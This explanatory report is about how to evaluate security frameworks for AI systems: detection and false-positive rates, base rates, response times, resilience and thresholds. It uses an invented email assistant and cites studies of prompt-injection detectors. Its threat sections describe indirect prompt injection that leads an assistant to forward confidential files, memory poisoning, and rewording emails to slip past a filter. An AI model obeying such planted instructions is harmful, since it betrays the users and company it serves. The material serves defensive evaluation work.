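# How to evaluate a security framework for an AI system: detection, response time, overhead and resilience

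## What is being evaluated, and what the four measures mean

A security framework for an AI system is the set of defences and procedures that protects the system from attack. It includes software, such as a filter that screens the model's inputs, and people who watch for incidents and repair whatever failed. Evaluators judge a framework by how well it detects attacks, how fast it responds, how many resources it uses (its overhead) and how well it holds up against a determined attacker (its resilience). Response time and resilience each have several meanings, so a supplier and a customer can easily use the same word for different quantities.

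This report uses an imaginary email assistant, with invented figures, as its example throughout. A company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks things up in the company's files, drafts replies and, on request, sends or forwards messages. Four defences protect it. An input filter, itself a small model, scores each incoming message for how much it resembles an attack and holds back those that score too high. The main model is hardened, meaning its developer trained it further to ignore commands in the mail it reads. A check on outgoing actions examines every message before it is sent, and blocks suspicious ones or asks the user about them. An incident team receives alerts, stops attacks in progress and repairs the defences afterwards.

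Real frameworks have much the same parts. Microsoft's security guidance for AI, for example, recommends filtering content in several layers, giving agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) only the permissions they need, keeping a human in the loop, and monitoring continuously, with a process for handling incidents.

### The attacks

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. An outsider might send the company an email containing a command to forward confidential files. Many writers, including Salbego (2026) in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, call this *indirect* prompt injection because the instructions come from a document, ticket or web page that the agent retrieves, not from its user. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection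 Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for it.

A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The attacker is the user, such as an employee who gets the assistant to write a fraudulent invoice. A filter that screens only incoming mail never checks the employee's request.

Poisoning corrupts the data that a system learns from or looks up. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how an attacker can slip malicious samples into the training data to cause a particular misbehaviour later. A doctored document in the company's shared files can have a similar effect without any change to the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that one such document can also corrupt an agent's long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.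 One attack in that survey planted false memories through ordinary queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2%. That rate covers only the planting, and the attacker must still find a way to benefit from the false memories.

Attackers can also use evasion, which means altering an input slightly so that a model makes an error. The best-known cases come from image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions stop signs that vision systems took for speed limit signs. The assistant's input filter is also a classifier, and an attacker can evade it by rewording an email until its score drops.

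Finally, theft can target the model or its data. Wang and Luan distinguish model extraction, in which an attacker copies a proprietary model by querying it, from attacks that recover training data or reveal whether a given record was part of it. These attacks interact with other kinds; for example, poisoning can make a model leak more about who is in its training data.

Where a defence sits limits what it can catch. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The input filter scores incoming mail, so it cannot flag a poisoned document that is already in the file store. Few attackers want to stay within one layer, however, and if the poisoned document leads to a suspicious outgoing message, the action check may stop it. The filter's detection rate therefore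 does not measure how well the whole framework detects attacks. Existing guidance does not cover every attack either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges on its security page, NIST's *AI Research*, that current frameworks cannot fully address evasion, model extraction or attacks on availability, among others.

### Threat model, baseline and utility

An evaluation result means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was able to do. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In a taxonomy published by NIST, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks in a similar way, by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft successor, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 November, focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment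 until 18 December.

That classification doesn't list the attacker's budget separately, yet budget can decide the result. One attacker might be a stranger who can send the company a single email and never learns what became of it. Another might be a rival who has bought the same assistant, knows how its filter works, and can try ten thousand versions of an email on a private copy before sending the best one. A framework that nearly always stops the stranger may seldom stop the rival. An attacker like the rival, who knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it, is called an adaptive attacker.

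Evaluators also need an unsecured baseline, which is the same system tested in the same way with the defence switched off. Suppose testers send the assistant 100 attack emails with the whole framework running, and only one gets confidential files out. The attack success rate, counted as a share of attempts, is 1%. (Some evaluators instead count the share of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, which is a different number, so the unit always has to be stated.) With every defence off, perhaps only 40 of the 100 emails would have worked, because the others were clumsy. In that case the framework prevented 39 successful attacks, not 99. The baseline must also fit the claim, so to find out what the input filter contributes, testers switch off only that filter.

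Utility is how well the system does its legitimate work, measured for instance as the share of ordinary requests that the assistant completes correctly. An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but no utility. Utility can fall even when the filter raises no false alarms. For example, a model trained heavily to ignore emailed commands may also ignore a manager's emailed request that the user wanted it to carry out. Testers therefore have to measure utility directly, with the framework on and off.

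### Detection: four outcomes and three rates

The input filter either flags or passes each message, and each message is either an attack or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. Here, testers ran 1,000 messages through the filter, 100 of them attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** (100) | 90 true positives | 10 misses |
| **Harmless** (900) | 18 false positives | 882 true negatives |

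The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, which here is 90/100, or 90%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags, which is 18/900, or 2%. Each of these rates is calculated from one row of the table. The flag rate uses both rows and is the share of all messages that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly, which is 108/1,000, or 10.8%. The chance that a flagged message is an attack is a separate figure that depends on how common attacks are.

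All of them depend on the threshold. The filter gives message *x* a score *s(x)* and flags it when the score reaches a threshold *t*, so that

- detection rate: *D(t)* = P(*s(x)* ≥ *t* | *x* is an attack)
- false-positive rate: *F(t)* = P(*s(x)* ≥ *t* | *x* is harmless)

Lowering *t* can add flags but never remove any, so neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate can fall. The operating point is the threshold the company actually uses, together with the detection and false-positive rates at that threshold. A detection rate alone doesn't identify the operating point, and any filter can reach 100% detection by flagging everything. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists false-positive and false-negative rates together among the measures of accuracy. It also recommends pairing these measures with realistic test sets that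 represent the expected use.

Detecting an attack is different from preventing it. An attack that the filter misses may still fail because the hardened model ignores it or the action check blocks it. The filter can also flag an attack without stopping it, for example if the flag only goes into a log that someone reads later.

### Response time: four clocks, and the attacker's own

Suppose an attack email arrives at nine on Monday morning. The filter takes 0.2 seconds to score it and lets it through, and within a minute the assistant has forwarded a folder of contracts to a stranger. At two on Wednesday afternoon, a member of the incident team notices the odd recipient in the logs. Forty minutes later, the team has turned off forwarding for the whole company. The following Tuesday, the team installs a retrained filter that catches the attack and turns forwarding back on.

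"Response time" could mean four things here. The first is the delay added to a request, 0.2 seconds, which belongs with overhead because every message incurs it, whether or not there is an attack. The second is the time to notice the incident, 53 hours. The third is the time to contain it, 40 minutes from noticing the incident to stopping the harm. The fourth is the time to repair the defence, about six days more. A supplier could truthfully advertise any of these, and the 40 minutes would look good even though it leaves out the two days in which nobody knew that files were leaving. Readers of such a figure need to know what starts and stops the clock.

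The incident team may not be able to make the repair itself. It can switch off forwarding, but if the company rents its model, only the developer can retrain it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants (SI stands for "super intelligence", used here for AI in general), lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. Repair also matters more if no defence works permanently. In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Under that model repair never ends, and the speed of repair is as much a property of the framework as the detection rate.

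Time to bypass is how long an attacker, or a tester playing one, needs to get past the defence for the first time. Longer is better, but the figure is meaningful only with a stated threat model, since the rival with a private copy will be quicker than the stranger. Comparing it with the defender's response times can show how little of the time the system works as intended. Suppose the attacker needs three days to get past each new version of the filter and starts afresh after every repair. Each cycle then has three days of normal, safe service, a little over two days of unnoticed leaks and about six days without forwarding, so the assistant works as the company wanted on roughly three days in eleven.

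### Resilience: resisting and recovering

Resilience also has two meanings, and NIST uses both within a few lines of its framework. NIST first calls AI systems resilient if they can "withstand unexpected adverse events", or can keep functioning and, where necessary, degrade safely and gracefully. It then distinguishes resilience from security, defining resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event" and security as including resilience along with avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks.

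It is safer to evaluate resistance under attack and recovery after failure separately, because a framework can be good at one and bad at the other. The email assistant might resist attacks for a year, then stay offline for two weeks after one successful poisoning because nobody kept a clean copy of its files. Another assistant might fail every month but be back within the hour. Which is preferable depends on the harm. Quick recovery helps a great deal when an attack only knocks out the service, but much less when the attack sends contracts to a stranger, since restoring the service does not bring the contracts back.

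NIST suggests metrics for most of this in the Playbook that accompanies its framework. The Playbook's *Measure* page gives five examples under Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience. It lists error rates and processing delay under Measure 2.3, and repair under Measure 1.2.

| Suggested metric | For the email assistant | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming activities (2.7) | Staged attacks by testers, and their results | Detection, resistance |
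| Frequency and rate of anomalous events (2.7) | Odd messages and actions per day | Detection |
| Incident response times (2.7) | Hours to notice and to contain | Response time |
| System down-time (2.7) | Hours without the assistant | Recovery |
| Time-to-bypass (2.7) | Hours until a tester gets a forbidden action through | Resistance |
| False-positive and false-negative rates (2.3) | Good mail held back, attacks let through | Detection |
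| Training times and prediction latency (2.3) | Cost of hardening the model, delay per message | Overhead |
| Time to response and time to repair (1.2) | Hours until work on a fault begins, days until the fix | Response time, recovery |

The list is only a starting point and sets no target values. A count of red-team exercises measures effort, not results, since a company could run many of them and fail them all. The rate of anomalous events is even harder to interpret, because it rises when attacks increase, when detection improves and when the filter raises more false alarms. The metrics are also optional, since NIST calls the Playbook voluntary and "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". The framework behind it is under revision.

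### Why the measures compete

Suppose the company makes its filter stricter. On the same test messages, it now flags 97 of the 100 attacks, up from 90, so the detection rate rises from 90% to 97%. It also flags 72 of the 900 harmless messages, up from 18, so the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 8%. An employee who receives 50 harmless messages a day now has an average of four held back, up from one. People who must release four good messages every day may begin to release everything without looking, which would undo the gain in detection.

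No formula can determine whether the stricter threshold is worth it. NIST says of trade-offs in general that analysis can show whether one exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values that matter in that setting. A law firm and a pizza chain could reasonably choose differently between the same two operating points.

A better check also adds overhead. Suppose the assistant takes two seconds to produce a reply, and the company adds a second, larger model that reviews each reply before it is sent. The review catches attacks that the simpler action check missed, but it takes one second, so every reply now takes three seconds, and the company pays to run two models. The company could avoid the delay by reviewing replies after they are sent, but it can't recall a sent email, so the review would help it notice attacks sooner without preventing them. Or it could review only the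 replies to messages that the input filter scored as doubtful. If those are a tenth of the total, the average added delay falls to a tenth of a second, but the larger model won't check attacks that the filter scored as clearly harmless.

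## Why a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate

The email assistant's filter flagged 108 of the 1,000 test messages, and 90 of those (83%) were attacks. But the testers had put 100 attacks into the set, and attacks make up a far smaller share of real mail. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the same filter at the same threshold flags about 201 of every 10,000 messages, and on average fewer than one of those is an attack. The detection rate is still 90% and the false-positive rate is still 2%, but more than 99% of the flags are now wrong.

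### From Bayes' rule to a day's alarms

The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, follows from Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate (the share of all inputs that are attacks), *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate. A randomly chosen input is a flagged attack with probability π*D*, and a flagged harmless input with probability (1 − π)*F*. Every flag is one or the other, so

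P(attack | flag) = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of the attacks. The table compares two false-positive rates, assuming a person spends five minutes on each alarm.

| | *F* = 1% | *F* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1% | about 17% |
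| Hours of review per day | about 840 | about 50 |

At the 1% false-positive rate the service needs more than a hundred full-time reviewers, and at the 0.05% rate it needs six or seven. Catching every attack would hardly help, since it would add only one true alarm a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 10,000, roughly the base rate of attacks.

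Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when attacks are rare. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, a detector that never flags anything is right about the other 999,900, so it is 99.99% accurate. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate is only 99% accurate.

### Where the argument comes from

Axelsson (1999) introduced the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detectors are programs that search a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they neglect the base rate, which is how common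 the disease is.

Axelsson then imagines a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur daily, and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of intrusions lowers that share to 58%, so a large drop in detection reduces precision only slightly. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day alongside at most two real ones.

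The longer journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), examines how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators no longer trust a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Axelsson also compared the 1-in-100,000 requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. The algebra applies to any detector, but the 1-in-100,000 figure was calculated for a hypothetical site, using probabilities that Axelsson called subjective.

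*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does the same calculation for prompt-injection detectors. Its best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out test data. F1 is the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are real attacks), and a perfect score is 1. If one input in ten were an attack, the detector's precision would be 89%. It would fall to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. An F1 score of 0.988 requires a precision above 97%, so attacks must have made up well over a tenth of the test set.

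### Which harmless inputs, and per what?

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless inputs the detector receives, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the detector. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs in its ordinary test set, but 31% of harmless prompts about security topics, which they drew from public collections. Many of these false positives scored above 0.9, close to the scores of real attacks, so a threshold high enough to remove them would also have missed attacks. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult and warn against reading the 31% as a forecast. Still, a company whose staff often discuss security should expect more false alarms than one whose staff rarely do.

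The false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as per tool output or per task. An agent may read many tool outputs (search results, files, confirmations) during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. If each harmless output has an independent chance *F* of being flagged, a task with *n* outputs has a 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. With *F* = 1% and *n* = 20, that chance is about 18%.

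Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks with no attacker present, which gave 339 outputs known to be harmless. PIGuard, an openly available detector, flagged 29.5% of the outputs, enough to block 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged nearly the same share of outputs, 30.1%, but would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks because its false alarms were spread over more of them. The false-positive rate per output therefore doesn't show how many tasks users would lose.

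### Ranking well and deciding badly

All these figures are for one operating point. To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate *D(t)* against the false-positive rate *F(t)* as the threshold *t* varies. A threshold that no input reaches gives the point (0, 0), and one that flags everything gives (1, 1). The curve for a detector that flags at random is the diagonal between these points. A useful detector's curve bends towards the top left corner, which represents catching every attack with no false alarms.

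The area under this curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for random flagging and 1 for perfect ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counted as half. AUC thus measures how well a detector ranks inputs and doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector needs a threshold to flag inputs. Here are the scores that two invented filters give to the same seven messages. Both use a threshold of 0.5.

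| Message | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Attack 2 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Attack 3 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Harmless 4 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Both filters rank every attack above every harmless message, so all 12 pairs are in the right order and both AUCs are 1. But Filter A flags nothing, so it misses all three attacks, while Filter B catches all three but also flags three of the four harmless messages. Filter A would make no errors with a threshold of 0.40, and neither would Filter B with a threshold of 0.92, but someone has to find those thresholds before the attacks arrive.

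In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that detectors with high AUCs can still have high rates of false positives or missed attacks. On one benchmark, Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 but wrongly flagged 89% of the harmless inputs. On another, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 (to two decimals) but missed 69% of the attacks. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, report a similar problem in filters for poisoned documents.

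The area under the ROC curve (AUC) averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a busy service can use only very low ones. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC. Two detectors could have very different detection rates there and still have the same AUC to two decimals.

A precision-recall curve handles rare attacks better than a ROC curve does. It plots precision against the detection rate, here called recall, so it measures false alarms relative to the attacks found. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argued that it is the more informative plot when one class is much rarer than the other. They also proved that one detector beats another everywhere on one plot if and only if it does so on the other. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore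 rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, drew both kinds of curve from one set of artificial scores, with classes in a ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looked excellent, but the precision-recall curve showed that the detector was too imprecise for many security uses.

The precision-recall curve, however, depends on the base rate of attacks in the test set. Shire and Kim's best detector had an area under the curve of 0.9985, but only 7% of its flags would be real at a base rate of one attack in a thousand. Evaluators can correct for this by recomputing precision from *D* and *F* at each threshold, with the base rate they expect in deployment.

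### Setting the threshold from costs

How low a precision is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a given input is an attack, *C*_FP the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, since it does harm only if the input is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of *pC*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C*_FP < *pC*_FN, which rearranges to

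*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

The common default threshold of 0.5 is right only if a false alarm and a missed attack are equally harmful. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls that default "most likely not optimal".

For a chat assistant that can only answer questions from web pages, a false alarm might cost $1 in annoyance and repeated work, and a miss, which puts a misleading sentence into an answer, might cost $9. The assistant should then flag an input when the probability of attack exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For an agent that pays invoices, a false alarm might cost $5 of a clerk's time and a miss might cost $20,000. The threshold is then 5/20,005, or about 0.025%, so the agent should hold a payment even if the chance of fraud is only 1 in 4,000.

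Compared with letting everything through, a detector saves money if the share of its alarms that are real exceeds the same fraction, *C*_FP/(*C*_FP + *C*_FN). Suppose each system receives the million daily requests from the earlier example, with 99 true alarms. At 1% false positives, the chat assistant's detector prevents $891 of harm a day, but its false alarms cost about $10,000, so the company would be better off without it. At 0.05%, the false alarms cost about $500, so the detector saves money. The payment agent's detector saves money even at 1%, when 99% of its alarms are false, because it prevents nearly $2 million in losses a day and its false alarms cost about $50,000.

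That calculation assumes that the clerks examine the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson's evidence about operators gives reason to doubt it.

The rule also needs a true probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Suppose a filter gives a message a score of 0.9, and its developers found that 90% of messages with that score were attacks in a test set that was half attacks. The odds of attack at that score are 9 to 1. In traffic with one attack per 10,000 inputs, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this message become 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The payment agent should still flag the message, but the chat assistant should let it through despite its score of 0.9.

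Costs also differ from case to case, as Elkan pointed out in a newsletter note, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001). If a false alarm costs the same $5, the threshold is 11% for a $40 invoice and about 0.001% for a $400,000 one. A payment agent that uses one threshold for all invoices will be too strict with some and too lax with others.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

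A detector's detection rate depends on its threshold. The email assistant's filter detects 90% of attacks at one threshold and 97% at a stricter one. If a supplier sold the two settings as different products, a comparison of detection rates alone would rank the second higher, even though both use the same detector. For a fair comparison, testers choose a false-positive rate, find the threshold at which each detector has that rate, and compare detection rates at those thresholds.

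Limiting false positives can greatly change a detector's detection rate. In Liu's tests, PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three quarters of the injected outputs from AgentDojo and wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless ones. With false positives held to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injected outputs.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors at several matched false-positive rates on about 24,000 inputs. The comparison included the largest version of the paper's own detector, also called PromptShield.

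| Detector | AUC | Detection at *F* = 1% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has a clearly higher AUC than InjecGuard, but which one detects more attacks depends on the false-positive rate. InjecGuard detects more at 1%, PromptGuard at 0.1%, and InjecGuard again at 0.05%. ProtectAI v1 can reach the lowest false-positive rates only by flagging nothing, because too many harmless inputs tie for the top score.

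Detectors should therefore be compared at a false-positive rate the service can handle. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at 1%, 5% and 10% false positives, on the grounds that most real prompts are harmless. For a service with a million requests a day, even 1% means 10,000 false alarms. But a stricter rate can greatly reduce detection. If PromptShield performed as in the table, moving from 1% to 0.05% would raise the share of that service's alarms that are real from about 1% to about 9%, but it would also raise the number of missed attacks from 5 a day to 52. The earlier example was therefore optimistic in assuming 99% detection at 0.05%.

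Testers also have to choose the threshold without using the evaluation data. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the evaluation data and wrote that they should have used separate validation data. Liu did the same and noted that it favours the detectors. Operators set a deployed detector's threshold in advance, so its false-positive rate on new traffic may differ from the target.

### Why very low rates need very large samples

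A false-positive rate of 0.05% means one false alarm in 2,000 harmless inputs, so a small test can't measure it. If a detector flags none of *n* independent harmless inputs, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Two detectors in Liu's study flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, so the true rate for each could be almost 0.9%, or nearly 9,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, testers need about 6,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

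Measuring the false-positive rate precisely takes even more benign inputs. Five false alarms in 10,000 inputs give an estimate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.12%. For the service that handles a million requests a day, that means roughly 160 to 1,170 daily false alarms. With 100 false alarms in 200,000 inputs, the estimate is the same, but the interval extends only about a fifth above or below it. Near-copies of the same message add little precision, because a detector will probably treat them all alike.

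Small samples are a particular problem for choosing thresholds. *PVDetector* (2026) sets thresholds for a false-positive rate of at most 1% on 100 harmless queries, which allows one false alarm. If testers pick the lowest threshold that meets this limit, the true rate will exceed 3% about one time in five.

### Does a second check make false alarms harmless?

False positives can matter less if a flag only sends the input to a second, more careful check. In the million-request service at 1% false positives, the second check receives 99 attacks among about 10,100 inputs, so the base rate rises from 0.01% to about 1%. Suppose it confirms 95% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless inputs. That leaves about 94 true alarms and 100 false ones, and the company has run the second check on only 1% of its traffic.

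The second check may wrongly confirm more than 1% of the harmless inputs it receives, because those inputs already looked like attacks to the first check. If it wrongly confirms 30% of them, 3,000 false alarms remain and only 3% of the confirmed alarms are real. Detectors can share false positives, and all three that Shire and Kim trained flagged the security-related prompts in their study at high rates. By contrast, *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested detectors for web agents and found that an ensemble of them had a false-positive rate close to the sum of its members' rates. Its members must have flagged mostly different harmless texts, so one of them could have cleared many of another's false alarms. But for some attacks the ensemble also caught far more than its best member, so a system that requires two such detectors to agree would miss attacks that only one of them can recognise.

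If the second check is a person, the false alarms still take up working hours and attention. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a journal article, describes the dilemma: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for waiting before responding. Waiting may suit a suspicious user whom the company can keep watching, but an agent about to send a payment needs an answer first. The objection therefore holds for a cheap, fast second check whose errors differ from those of the first, and evaluators have to measure these properties on the inputs the first check flagged.

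### What the theory cannot supply

The formulas need a base rate, which companies seldom know. When attacks are rare, a company can't reliably estimate it by solving for π in the flag rate, π*D* + (1 − π)*F*, because even a small error in *F* greatly changes the estimate. In the million-request service, the flag rate is 1.0098% and the true false-positive rate is 1%. If the company believes its false-positive rate is 0.99%, its estimate of the number of attacks doubles. If it believes the rate is 1.01%, the estimate falls to about zero.

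Costs are just as hard to estimate. The $9 cost of a misleading answer was made up, and if the true figure were $200, the chat assistant's detector would be worth running at a 1% false-positive rate after all. Different people may also bear the costs, for instance when users put up with the false alarms and the company pays for the misses.

Finally, attackers can change both π and *D*. At the 1% setting, a campaign of 10,000 attacks in one day would make half of the alarms real. An attacker who finds a way around the filter lowers *D*, and with it the share of alarms that are real. The company might not notice, because if the detection rate fell from 99% to 5%, the daily number of alarms would drop only from about 10,100 to about 10,000.

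## What audits of published evaluations have found

Axelsson warned security researchers about base rates in 1999. Several groups have since audited published papers to find out whether later researchers heeded such warnings. They read a set of papers and record which known faults each contains. This shows how common a fault is, but finding one in a paper doesn't prove that the defence fails, because a badly tested defence may still work.

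### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

Arp and colleagues audited 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. The papers used machine learning to detect malware, network intrusions, flaws in source code and similar problems, so the audit is mostly of historical interest to anyone protecting a language model. However, the faults it found could occur in a test of any detector. The table illustrates each fault using the email assistant's filter. The percentages are the share of papers in which the fault was at least partly present.

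| Pitfall | How it could occur in a test of the email filter | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | All the test mail comes from one unusual company | 90% |
| Data snooping | The filter trains on attacks newer than the test mail | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers an attacker who targets the filter itself | over 50% |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | The filter never handles live mail, and the authors don't discuss the limits of that | over 50% |
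| Inappropriate measures | The authors report only accuracy | over 50% |
| Spurious correlations | Every test attack has the same sender, and the filter learns the address | at least 20% |
| Label inaccuracy | Another filter's guesses serve as the right answers | at least 17% |
| Biased parameter selection | The testers tune the threshold on the test mail | at least 17% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The testers never try a simple keyword list | at least 17% |
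| Base-rate neglect | The authors ignore how rare attacks are in real mail | at least 17% |

Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers' authors discussed only 22% of the instances. Base-rate neglect was fully present in just 10% of papers, but inappropriate measures affected more than half, and readers who learn only a detector's accuracy can't apply a base rate to it themselves.

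Two reviewers read each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements with a third present. Their agreement before this was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a text was unclear, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. The selection of papers is weaker, because Arp and colleagues chose papers that used machine learning prominently and covered many topics rather than sampling at random. With only 30 papers, each one also changes a percentage by more than three points.

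The auditors also asked the papers' authors for their views. Of the 135 contacted, 49 replied, representing 13 of the papers. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the faults, though they acknowledged fewer than three on average. About three quarters agreed that base-rate neglect is frequent in security papers, but fewer than half thought it was easy to avoid.

### How much a fault can inflate a result

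To measure the effect of flaws in evaluation, Arp and colleagues re-ran published systems in four fields. In one experiment, they trained Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%, so the share it missed more than quadrupled. The detector had partly learned to recognise the app store, since Google Play's web address was among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. Accuracy hid this sampling problem, falling only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malware ten to one.

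Two other experiments concern baselines in the sense of competing methods, usually simpler ones. An evaluation needs such a baseline to show whether a defence's complexity is justified, as well as the unsecured baseline to show whether the defence achieves anything.

VulDeePecker is a neural network with 1.2 million parameters that looks for flaws in source code. It found 81.8% of the flawed snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. A simple linear classifier with about 66,000 parameters found 96.3% at the same false-positive rate, although the two had nearly identical AUCs (0.984 and 0.986).

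The other system, Kitsune, detects attacks on networks of small devices. It computes 115 features for every packet and passes them through 13 neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is abnormal. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

The success of a rule as crude as counting packets shows that the test was too easy to justify Kitsune's complexity. The test data came from a two-hour recording of a laboratory network with three computers and nine other devices. The simulated attack flooded that network with traffic, and the harmless traffic seems to have stopped as soon as the attack began. A real attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic. Because the test used only a laboratory network, it doesn't establish that counting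 packets is a good defence or how either detector would do on a real network.

Some faults do less harm than they first appear. Programs that identify a programmer from coding style lost 48% of their accuracy when Arp and colleagues removed unused code from the test files, because many programmers had pasted a personal template into all their files. After retraining on cleaned files, the programs were only 6% to 7% less accurate than at the start, so the original evaluations overstated the programs' accuracy but the methods largely worked. Arp and colleagues took all four cases from fields in which they had published, so the cases illustrate what these faults can do but don't give an average effect.

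### New faults with language models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) similarly audited security research on large language models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 by keyword and kept all 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the work. This is closer to a census than the earlier sample of 30, although a keyword search can miss papers. Some of the 72 papers test the security of language models, and others use the models for security work such as finding flaws in code.

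The audit looked for nine faults:

- training on web data that attackers could have poisoned
- relying on labels that a language model produced and nobody checked
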